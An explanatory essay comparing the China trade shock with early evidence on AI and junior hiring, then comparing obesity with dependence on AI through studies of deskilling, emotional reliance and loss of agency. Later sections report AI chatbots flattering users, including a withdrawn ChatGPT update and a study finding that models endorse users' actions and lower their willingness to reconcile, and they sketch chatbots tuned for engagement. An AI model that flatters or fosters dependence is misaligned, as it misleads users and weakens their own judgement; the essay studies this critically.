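The United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization a year later. Over the next decade, Chinese exports put heavy pressure on American manufacturing, especially textiles and furniture. Economists had mostly expected workers to adjust quickly. They thought someone who lost a job in a textile mill would find one in another industry or move to a town with more work, and everybody would gain from cheaper clothes. In *The China shock*, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson write that China's rise challenged much of what economists believed about how workers adjust.

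They had first measured the damage by comparing places. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the country into commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work, and calculated how exposed each zone was to Chinese imports:

exposure of zone *i* = sum over all industries *j* of (*L*ᵢⱼ ÷ *L*ⱼ) × (Δ*M*ⱼ ÷ *L*ᵢ)

*L*ᵢⱼ is the number of people in the zone who work in the industry, *L*ⱼ is the number who work in it nationally, and *L*ᵢ is the zone's whole workforce. Δ*M*ⱼ is the rise in American imports of that industry's goods from China. If those imports rise by $10 billion for furniture, a zone with 100,000 workers and 5 per cent of the country's furniture jobs has an exposure of $5,000 per worker. A zone of the same size with 0.1 per cent of those jobs has an exposure of $100 per worker.

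Imports can also rise because American factories are already failing, so they may be a result of job losses rather than a cause. Autor and colleagues therefore used only the growth in imports that they could predict from China's sales of the same goods to other rich countries. Those sales mostly reflect Chinese factories becoming better and cheaper. But if machines were replacing furniture makers in every rich country at once, the researchers might still attribute some of those job losses to imports.

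More exposed zones had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force, and their residents received more in disability, retirement and unemployment payments. By a conservative estimate, Chinese competition explained a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. The three economists, working with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, later estimated the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. SciTechDaily gives the upper figure and counts 1 million of those jobs in manufacturing. A loss of 2.4 million jobs averages about 200,000 a year, while roughly 20 million Americans are laid off or dismissed in an ordinary year. The losses were therefore much easier to see in a furniture town than in national statistics.

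Areas exposed to Chinese import competition did not adjust quickly. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that the shock levelled off in 2010 but that these areas still had lower employment and lower income per person in 2019. They found little growth in other kinds of work to make up for the lost factory jobs, and few people moved away. Low-wage workers lost the most earnings.

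Economists were slow to recognise the shock, since the 2013 estimate appeared three years after the shock had stopped growing. People in the affected towns noticed sooner, because they knew when a factory closed and who had lost their jobs. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) note that individual closings eliminate relatively few jobs in one place but still get national publicity. In their sample of press coverage, 54 per cent of reports mentioned market forces as a cause, 45 per cent mentioned General Motors and 27 per cent mentioned the government. People realised only gradually how many jobs had been lost in total and that the towns were not recovering.

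### How much did imports really explain?

Estimates of China's share in the decline vary widely. The 2013 figure was a quarter. The 2021 paper attributes 55 per cent of the fall in the share of the population working in manufacturing between 2000 and 2019, or 1.54 percentage points, to import competition. SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, puts China's share of manufacturing job losses from 2001 to 2019 at 59.3 per cent. Some of the gap arises because these figures cover different periods and measure slightly different things.

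Bertrand (2021), commenting on the second paper, questioned how important the shock had been for the national decline, but added that this did not detract from the finding that it had badly hurt some communities for a long time. According to a critique published by the think tank AEI, the shock may have reduced manufacturing employment much less than most people believe, or may even have raised it.

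That last suggestion can be reconciled with the evidence from exposed towns, because a comparison between places measures only the difference between them. Suppose Chinese competition lowers manufacturing employment by 4 per cent in exposed zones, while cheap Chinese parts raise it by 3 per cent everywhere. Employment then falls by 1 per cent in exposed zones and rises by 3 per cent in sheltered ones. The comparison correctly finds a gap of 4 points, but if most factory workers live in sheltered zones, the country as a whole has gained manufacturing jobs. The local comparison can't show whether cheap parts really helped that much.

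The local harm is much better established than the national total, and it is compatible with an overall gain from trade. Hanson told the Brookings Institution that "nothing in our paper challenges the idea that free trade raises gross domestic product", and SCCEI reports that 6.3 per cent of Americans had lower real incomes because of the shock, even after allowing for cheaper goods. An economy can therefore grow while one group in it suffers for twenty years, and people worry that AI could have this effect on office workers.

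### Blaming trade

Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, found that in US public discussion as of 2018, lost factory jobs were blamed mainly on trade and not on automation. Whether this was a mistake depends on which estimate in the dispute above is correct. People blamed trade far too much if Chinese imports explain a quarter of the decline, but those who blamed mainly trade for the losses since 2000 were about right if imports explain 59 per cent.

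The cause people blame for job losses can affect what they want done. In two experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, Mutz varied whether people attributed job losses to trade or automation and found important consequences for public opinion. But just telling people about automation may do little to change their views. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies by the political scientist Baobao Zhang in which participants read that automation was a much greater threat to jobs than immigration or trade, but continued to oppose immigration and trade as before.

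These results are less contradictory than they look. Zhang's participants learned about a threat to future jobs, and they could accept it without changing their minds about what caused past job losses. Many people also dislike trade or immigration for reasons that have little to do with jobs, so correcting their economic beliefs probably wouldn't change their political views.

Surveys of American workers give some support to the idea that people blame foreigners for the effects of machines. Workers whose jobs are easier to computerise are more likely to oppose trade and to want less immigration, even after allowing for education, party and competition from imports. But they are not clearly more likely to want the government to discourage outsourcing, which is surprising if they think foreigners are taking their work. The correlation also can't show what these workers believe. They may oppose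 trade because they mistakenly blame it for the effects of machines, or because of something else that people in routine jobs have in common.

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, avoided this problem by telling people why the jobs had been lost. Participants in their online surveys considered layoffs that had one of six causes: new technology, a change in demand, bad management or one of three kinds of outsourcing abroad. They then chose between no government action, payments to the workers, and protection from imports.

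Reading about most kinds of layoffs sharply increased participants' support for government action, and they leaned heavily towards trade protection. Demand for protection rose most when jobs were outsourced, particularly to a poorer country. The effect was large enough that supporters of Hillary Clinton who had read about a trade shock were as protectionist as supporters of Donald Trump who had not. More surprisingly, demand for protection also rose when the cause was new technology. The survey had told these participants the cause, yet they still favoured a remedy that would not address it. So correcting people's beliefs about why jobs disappear might not be enough to change the policies they support.

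Di Tella and Rodrik found that bad management was the only cause of job loss that did not significantly raise demand for protection, and the only one that made people want larger payments to the workers. This may be because a bad manager is clearly to blame and the employees have obviously done nothing wrong. If so, having someone to blame may affect what help people think victims deserve as well as how angry they get. But Di Tella and Rodrik did not test this explanation, and bad management differs from the other causes in several ways.

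### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence on AI and employment comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

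They found no general loss of jobs. Employment rose by about 6 per cent across the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among older workers in the same occupations.

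Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this or any specific share of it. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and the estimate depends on which differences the researchers account for. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
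|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. After adjusting for all three differences, the remaining gap could plausibly be due to chance. It is not obvious that the calculation should include education. Leaving it out exaggerates AI's effect if graduates are doing worse because the pandemic disrupted their studies, but including it hides part of that effect if they are doing worse because language models are good at exactly what universities teach.

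The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the government's large American Community Survey. The survey figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources' figures are close for professional, information and financial services and furthest apart for education, health and public administration. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm, so some young people missing from its records may be working for smaller employers.

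### Remote work and other explanations

Jobs that a language model can help with are often jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that researchers have been too quick to blame AI for a decline in junior hiring that remote work may have caused. A firm whose experienced staff work from home may find beginners harder to train, and so hire fewer of them. Using 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, they found that the link between AI and the decline became much weaker once they accounted for remote work.

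The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. The economist David Deming notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning) that the relative decline in junior hiring started in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out. A New York Fed analysis described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) also found that firms were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that could be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young people's unemployment.

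Yet remote work can't easily explain everything in the payroll data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. The two teams use different data and define "junior" differently, one by age and the other by the seniority of the role. More tellingly, young people's employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations even among jobs that are hard to do from home. Bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks, for example, have high AI exposure but can't easily work from home.

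AI alone can't easily explain a decline that started early, but it could still be a later cause. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and then fell back by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned them to their 2018 and 2019 level by around November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. A return to normal would explain only the first 13. Deming's title also suggests that remote work may have prepared the way for AI, since a firm that has already turned a junior's work into written instructions and shared files can more easily hand it over to software.

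Research on unemployment is less alarming. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, cite a 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. In *Class of 2026*, the Economic Policy Institute reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not responsible. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* adds that only 3.7 per cent of firms reported using AI in September 2023, when graduates' prospects had already been getting worse for years.

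These findings weaken the case that AI has caused mass unemployment among graduates, which the payroll study does not claim. They are weaker evidence about junior office jobs. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst and takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who starts a master's degree has probably left the labour force. Unemployment could stay flat even though neither got the career start they expected.

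### Why a missing vacancy leaves few traces

The gap in the payroll data comes from fewer hires rather than more departures. Since 2022, young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, by at least as much as young workers elsewhere. This makes the harm difficult to see. A layoff produces a dismissal letter, usually a claim for unemployment benefit and, if it is large enough, a legal notice to the authorities, and the person laid off knows exactly when it happened. When a manager decides not to advertise a post, none of this happens. If the person who would have got the job has never worked before, she usually can't claim unemployment insurance in the United States, and rules requiring firms to report AI-related layoffs wouldn't cover her either.

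Reduced hiring also takes years to show fully in employment figures. For example, an occupation might have 1,000 young workers. Each year a quarter of them leave or grow too old for the category, and employers hire 250 replacements. If employers permanently cut hiring by a fifth, to 200 a year, the number of young workers falls to 950 after the first year and gradually approaches 800.

| Years after the cut | Young workers employed | Change from the start |
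|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | −5% |
| 2 | 913 | −9% |
| 3 | 884 | −12% |
| 4 | 863 | −14% |
| Eventually | 800 | −20% |

In the first year after employers cut hiring, the job loss could look like ordinary variation. The employment figures then keep getting worse even though employers have changed nothing since the cut. The gap in the payroll data may therefore have widened from 15 to 19 per cent because AI is replacing more entry-level work each year, or because of a single earlier fall in hiring. Researchers could tell the difference sooner from hiring rates than from employment totals.

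### From furniture towns to offices

The China trade shock is an imperfect guide to AI partly because it was easier to measure. Customs officers record imports, so Autor and colleagues knew how much furniture came from China each year. No one keeps a comparable record of tasks that move from people to software. Researchers instead estimate which tasks a model could do, or use data on what people ask it to do, but neither method shows that a particular firm replaced anyone.

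Location is also a weaker clue to the cause of job losses from AI. Imports hit places that specialised in a few products, while receptionists and junior accountants work almost everywhere. In the payroll data, employment of the most exposed young workers fell in every region of the United States, by about 21 per cent in the West and 7 per cent in the South. That difference is much smaller than the one between a town that makes furniture and a town that doesn't.

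But economists have been far quicker this time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their first version in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, and the public had already begun to expect job losses. If AI repeats the China trade shock, the slow recovery is probably the part to worry about. Economists overestimated how easily displaced workers would find other work, and a young person who misses her first office job lacks the experience that would help her find another.

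### Blaming AI too much

Early attention to AI job losses risks leading people to blame AI for losses that have other causes. OPB reports that many recent graduates say AI is making it harder to find a job. Some of them may be right, but hiring rates have fallen since 2022 for all age groups and in occupations with little exposure to AI, so many would have struggled even without AI.

Employers may encourage people to blame the wrong cause for job losses. A chief executive who hired too many people during the pandemic can tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient, which sounds much better than admitting the error. A company that sells AI has a further motive, because the claim also advertises its product. Conversely, a firm that has replaced its claims handlers with software may call the change a restructuring to avoid bad publicity.

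Rost and Stephany's mid-2026 survey of managers at 1,435 German firms hints at how hard it is to separate AI's effect on hiring from ordinary business trouble. Among firms whose revenue had just fallen and looked likely to fall again, 41.9 per cent expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years, compared with 28.5 per cent of firms with more mixed revenue. For experienced staff, the figures were 41 and 22.6 per cent.

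Struggling firms may have more reason to replace people with software because they need to save money. Or their managers may be crediting AI with cuts that falling revenue would have forced anyway. Managers had little to gain from impressing the survey's researchers, so if they were exaggerating AI's role, they had probably persuaded themselves. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and it recorded what managers expected, not what they did. Growing firms were also more likely than those with mixed revenue to expect AI to change their hiring, though they disagreed about whether hiring would rise or fall.

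### Telling the two errors apart

To find out whether people blame AI too much or too little for job losses, researchers would have to compare the cause that a firm or its workers give with what happened inside the firm.

| What the firm's records show | People blame AI | People blame something else |
|---|---|---|
| Software took over the tasks, and output held up with fewer staff | Correct | AI gets too little blame |
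| Orders fell, and staff did the same tasks as before | AI gets too much blame | Correct |

The records would need to include when the firm started using AI for each kind of task, its sales and output, and its vacancies and hires by age and occupation. Data on layoffs alone would not be enough, because most of the evidence so far concerns people whom firms never hired. Researchers would also need data on similar firms that did not adopt AI, to estimate what would have happened without it. Even then, the comparison could mislead, since firms that adopt AI early may already have been planning to shrink or grow.

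A firm's own records also may not show AI's part in its decline. A translation agency that buys no software may lose its customers to a rival that does. Its orders would fall while its translators worked as before, so the table would wrongly count it as a case in which AI was not to blame. Chinese imports did damage in the same way, by taking orders from American factories that had changed nothing. Researchers would therefore have to follow whole industries as well as single firms.

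Researchers can do little of this with the best American data at present. ADP gives them anonymous records, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't match a firm's payroll to information about its use of AI and could only compare states. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell furthest, by about 19 per cent, in the states where people used Anthropic's Claude models most relative to the size of the workforce. This is what we would expect if AI were responsible, but those states may also have more remote work and technology companies.

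## Harms bound up with benefits, from obesity to dependence on AI

Some slow harms come from things people enjoy, and overeating is the most familiar example. Dependence on AI could cause harm in the same way. Someone who lets an AI system write her letters and settle her arguments gets something she wants each time, so she will happily keep using it even if she is slowly becoming worse at writing or deciding. Such harms may be especially easy to overlook, because people tend to think that things they like are safe. By contrast, a person who loses a job to software knows she has lost something, even if she is wrong about the cause.

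### Liking a thing and thinking it safe

Psychologists call this tendency the affect heuristic. People judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing from their overall feeling about it. In reality, risk and benefit should rise together if anything, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. But people usually rate vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes as the reverse. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that this inverse link depended on how people felt about each activity or technology. People who liked one tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high.

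Careful reasoning could produce the same pattern. Someone asked how risky nuclear power is might subtract its benefits from its dangers and report the difference. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) tested this by having 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items on seven-point scales. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. If feeling is quicker than analysis, the hurried students should rely more on feeling.

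The table gives the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings for some of the items. A negative correlation means students who saw more benefit in an item tended to see less risk in it.

| Item | With time limit | Without time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic drinks | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| Chemical plants | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Pesticides | −0.47 | −0.07 |
| Mobile phones | −0.36 | −0.44 |
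| Nuclear power plants | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Average of all 23 items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The link was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. But the groups were small, and when Finucane and colleagues calculated a correlation for each student instead, the averages were −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline significance. Even the unhurried students spent only about 5.5 seconds on each risk rating, compared with 4.4 seconds for the hurried ones. Time pressure may not increase reliance on feeling in other tasks. Philips, Pachur and colleagues found in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* that it did not widen the difference between choices that involve strong feelings and those that don't.

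Finucane and colleagues' second experiment is more relevant to AI. More than 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. A text about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and also raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not discuss benefits. But even when a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved in the predicted direction only 45 per cent of the time. It moved the opposite way 23 per cent of the time and otherwise stayed the same.

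*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The changes below are averages on a ten-point scale.

| What the text argued | Predicted effect | Change found |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit rating falls | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rating rises | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk rating falls | −0.62 |
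| The benefit is low | Risk rating rises | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. Praising a technology's benefits made people think it less risky, but playing down its benefits did not make them think it riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news that benefits are low may be too dull to change how people feel. They also stress that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. People may simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

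Another possible explanation was that people who rate risk and benefit together try to make the two answers consistent. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) had separate groups of young Swedes rate the risks and the benefits of 64 activities. The correlation between the groups' average ratings was −0.86, almost the same as the −0.85 among people who rated both, which rules out consistency as the main cause. But the list included reading a book and taking ecstasy, and someone judging calmly would also rate reading as safer and more beneficial. Their second study is better evidence that intuition plays a part, because the strength of the inverse link varied with people's ability to notice and override a wrong first answer.

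If these results carry over to AI, an advertisement about the hours a chatbot saves could make it seem safer without giving any information about safety. A campaign that called the same chatbot overrated would probably not make users more careful. However, none of these experiments tested AI, and many people are equally excited and concerned about it, which makes it hard to predict what they would conclude about its risks.

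### How small surpluses become kilograms

Obesity is a good test of the idea that small choices add up, because researchers can calculate their effect on weight. Kevin Hall, then at the US National Institutes of Health, and colleagues modelled how weight responds to diet in *Quantification of the effect of energy imbalance on bodyweight* (2011). Their rule of thumb, restated in *Impact of Fiscal Policy for Sugar-Sweetened Beverages*, is that a lasting change in energy intake of 100 kilojoules (kJ) a day changes an adult's weight by about 1 kg. That is 24 kilocalories (kcal) a day, or about a teaspoon and a half of sugar. Half of the weight change comes within about one year and 95 per cent within about three.

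The weight gain stops because a heavier body uses more energy, until it burns all of the extra 100 kJ. An older rule, which counts every 7,700 surplus kcal as a kilogram, ignores this adjustment and would predict a gain of more than 11 kg after ten years from the same teaspoon and a half of sugar. One small bad habit therefore adds much less weight than people often claim. *Effect of Using the Food Quotient as a Proxy* points out that people have to keep increasing how much they eat to keep gaining weight.

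A rough version of Hall's rule makes the difference clear. If the body completes half of the remaining change each year, a rise of *E* kJ a day adds this many kilograms after *t* years:

weight gain = (*E* ÷ 100) × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)

This is slightly slower than Hall's rule, completing 87.5 per cent of the change in three years instead of 95 per cent. The table compares a person who eats an extra 100 kJ a day from the start with one who adds another 100 kJ a day at the start of every year.

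| Years | One rise of 100 kJ a day | A further rise every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg |
| 3 | 0.9 kg | 2.1 kg |
| 5 | 1.0 kg | 4.0 kg |
| 10 | 1.0 kg | 9.0 kg |

By the tenth year, the second person eats 1,000 kJ (about 240 kcal) a day more than at the start. She never increased her diet by more than a teaspoon and a half of sugar at a time, and she gained less than 3 grams a day on average, too little to notice on a bathroom scale.

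Something like this happened in the United States. While obesity was spreading, Americans on average ate only about 30 kJ a day more than they burned, according to Global Family Doctor's *Models to quantification weight gain and weight loss*, a summary of Hall's 2011 research. But maintaining their higher weight took about 900 kJ a day more than before, which corresponds to 9 kg by Hall's rule.

A UK government expert group calculated that 20-to-40-year-olds in England gained a median of 6.2 kg between 1999 and 2009, on a daily surplus of 16 kcal. By Hall's rule, someone who wanted to lose those 6.2 kg for good would have to eat about 150 kcal a day less. People can easily confuse the two numbers, but a harm that builds up in small steps may still take a large change to undo.

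The rule describes averages and may not predict a particular person's weight change well. *A numerical and analytical evaluation*, a 2026 critique of energy-balance models, found that measured energy imbalance predicted individual weight change poorly even under tightly controlled conditions. Water makes up much of any short-term change in weight, which may explain some of the poor prediction, but the finding is still a good reason not to promise any individual a one-kilogram change for a teaspoon and a half of sugar.

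### Willpower and the food on offer

Boyd Swinburn and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in 2011 that the main cause of obesity was a change in the food supply, which had made processed food cheaper, easier to get and better marketed. People who explain obesity by personal choice can point out that adults decide what to eat, that most know cake is fattening, and that many people stay slim in towns full of fast food. But weight rose in many countries within a few decades, and it is hard to believe that self-control collapsed in all of them at about the same time.

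The two sides partly answer different questions. Habits and heredity may explain why one brother is heavier than the other, while the food supply explains why both are heavier than their father was at their age. Neither answer settles who should address the weight gain.

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known experiment on the food supply. Ultra-processed foods are industrial products made mostly from cheap ingredients and additives, with little whole food in them. Twenty adults stayed in a hospital ward for four weeks and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for the other two, in random order. The meals offered on both diets contained about the same calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre, and participants could eat as much as they liked.

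Participants ate 508 kcal more per day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster but did not rate them as significantly more pleasant. Willpower is a hard way to explain the difference in intake, because the same people ate both diets under the same instructions.

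Why they ate more is less clear. The solid food in the ultra-processed meals had about 85 per cent more calories per gram. The meals also had a slightly lower share of protein, which Hall and colleagues calculate could explain up to half of the difference if people eat until they have had enough protein. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a 2025 reanalysis of the same trial, puts more weight on the possibility that the unprocessed diet led people to eat unusually little.

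The trial also can't show what people would weigh after years of eating such food. By Hall's rule, an extra 508 kcal a day would eventually add about 21 kg, but the excess was already shrinking during the two weeks. *When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* also warns against extrapolating from such a short trial. Longer studies mostly observe what people choose to eat, and *Ultra-Processed Foods Controversy* notes that people who eat a lot of ultra-processed food may also smoke more, exercise less and have lower incomes. A later trial found a smaller difference. According to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, 55 people with overweight or obesity followed each diet for eight weeks, with both diets designed to meet British healthy-eating guidelines. They lost about 2 per cent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1 per cent on ultra-processed food.

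Participants in the 2019 trial did not choose their diet or pay for it, so personal choice could have had little effect. Outside the ward, ultra-processed food can be a sensible choice. Hall and colleagues estimated that the ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day cost $106 a week for the ultra-processed meals and $151 for the unprocessed ones.

### Products designed to hold attention

The participants rated the two diets similarly. If people can eat much more of something without enjoying it more, then how much they consume is a poor measure of what it is worth to them. Companies that run apps usually judge their products by consumption, because minutes and messages are easier to measure than users' regret.

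Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on a million people each. The new version ends every answer by offering to do something more, and its users send 4 per cent more messages, so the company adopts it. The company can't tell from the message count whether the offers are useful or just make conversations harder to leave. Eighteen changes of this size would double the number of messages (1.04¹⁸ ≈ 2.03), even though nobody at the company had decided that people should talk to a chatbot twice as much.

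In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT because it praised and agreed with users too much. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Users had complained within days, so the correction was quick. They would have been much less likely to complain about a change they liked.

The comparison with food and social media has limits. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. One that charges a monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra message, so it may prefer subscribers who use the product sparingly. But it still wants them to renew, and they are more likely to renew if they can no longer manage without the product.

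### Evidence of dependence on AI

Evidence that professionals can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths. The centres used AI only on some days, so the researchers could see how well doctors did without it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

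The doctors were experienced, and a fall of 6 percentage points could mean missed cancers. But the study had no comparison centres that never adopted AI, so the fall could have other causes, such as a change in the patients or a heavier workload. Even with AI switched on, doctors found growths in 25.3 per cent of patients, below their earlier rate without it. Randomised trials have generally found that AI improves detection, so either the doctors lost more skill than AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer growths to find, which would also explain some of the apparent loss of skill.

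*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) gives firmer evidence about learning, from a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly than students without one. In the exam, where no one had a chatbot, they scored 17 per cent worse. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers did even better in practice, and no worse in the exam than students who had practised without a chatbot. AI can therefore leave people less able without it, but the effect depends on the design. The students were learning a skill for the first time, so the experiment does not show whether people lose skills they already have.

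Emotional dependence is harder to test, because researchers can't easily make people use a chatbot heavily. In 2025, Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported on a four-week trial with 981 participants. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, but let them decide how long to use the chatbot each day. Participants who used it for longer were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Heavy use may have contributed to these problems, but lonely people may also have talked to the chatbot more, and the trial can't show how much each explanation accounts for the link.

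Flattery may increase dependence by making a chatbot pleasant to consult. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. In two experiments, 1,604 people got advice about personal conflicts from either a flattering or a less flattering model. Those given the flattering model came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

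That last result is a typical case of the affect heuristic, since people thought better of the adviser whose advice may have harmed them. But "dependence" in the paper's title means that participants said they were willing to use the model again. Cheng and colleagues did not follow them long enough to learn whether they came to need it.

Anthropic has looked for signs of lost agency in real conversations with its Claude models. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations by whether they could distort users' beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. In some, users asked Claude to write emotionally important messages and appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were more common in conversations about relationships and became more common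 over time.

Users rated conversations with this potential for harm more highly than other conversations. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's judgement against her own values, which suggests that some people noticed the harm afterwards. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

A rate per conversation may understate how many people are affected, because one person can have hundreds of conversations. It may also overstate the harm, since the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm and could not see what happened after the chat ended. The rise over time might reflect a change in who uses Claude or what they trust it with. A replication by researchers outside the company that sells Claude would also be useful.

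Together, these studies are good evidence that using AI can make people perform worse without it in some settings, and that people like some of the AI responses that are bad for them. But the studies lasted weeks or months, or covered single conversations, and none has shown the steady loss of agency over years that a creeping risk would require.

### Where the comparison with obesity fails

Dependence on AI has no simple measure like body weight, which anyone can check and a clinic can compare with its level ten years earlier. Colonoscopy is unusual because doctors perform the same task thousands of times and record the results, so a decline in their skill can be measured. Nobody keeps comparable figures on how well managers judge an argument, or whether people can still end a quarrel without advice.

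The consequences of obesity are also much better known than those of dependence on AI. Excess weight raises the risk of diabetes, heart disease and several cancers, and researchers can estimate by how much. A person who can no longer write a business letter unaided may not need that skill, just as most people in rich countries no longer need to know how to sharpen a scythe.

Handing over a task can free time and attention for something better, which surplus fat rarely does. A doctor who lets software write her notes may spend the extra ten minutes listening to the patient, and a student who lets it format references may read another book. A study that tests people only on the task they handed over will find the loss of skill but miss these gains. To weigh one against the other, researchers would also have to measure what people did with the time they saved.

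Comparing dependence on AI to obesity may understate the risk in one respect. Weight gain slows over time because a heavier body burns more energy, whereas dependence could accelerate. Someone who writes less becomes a worse writer, which gives her more reason to let AI write for her next time. No long study has shown this happening with AI, but if it does, a small change of habit could have a larger effect than it would with food.

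### Delegation and loss of agency

A useful measure of lost agency is whether people could still do a task themselves, check the AI's result or refuse to use AI. How much they delegate to AI would not measure lost agency, because people have always delegated work.

An accountant who lets software add up her columns keeps her agency, because she could add them by hand, would notice a total ten times too large and can close the program. Her colleague lets software decide which expenses are deductible. After six years he can't explain its decisions or spot a bad one, and his employer sets deadlines that nobody could meet without it. He has lost agency even if the software is usually right, because he can no longer act when it is wrong.

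By this standard, the Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot fell short on the first ability, since they did worse when working alone. Flattery threatens the second, because people just told they are right have less reason to check. None of the studies measured the third, the ability to refuse, though it may be the first that people lose at work. An employee whose firm has reorganised around AI can keep all her skills and still have no real choice about using it.

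Applied strictly, the test would condemn too much. Hardly anyone can check the design of a bridge or the brakes of a train, and walking instead is rarely practical. Passengers keep their agency because independent inspectors check these things for them and can close the line. Similarly, a patient doesn't need to understand the AI that helps with her colonoscopy if her doctor can overrule it and someone else tests how well it works. This protection fails if the people doing the checking come to rely on the same AI, and individual dependence could then become part of gradual disempowerment.

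The test can also be too lenient. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to leave his wife, then sends her the message it wrote. He could have decided for himself, read the message critically, and chosen not to send it. He still has every ability the test covers, yet he let a machine make one of the most important decisions of his life. With long division, it is enough that people can do it if they have to, but some decisions are theirs only if they actually make them.

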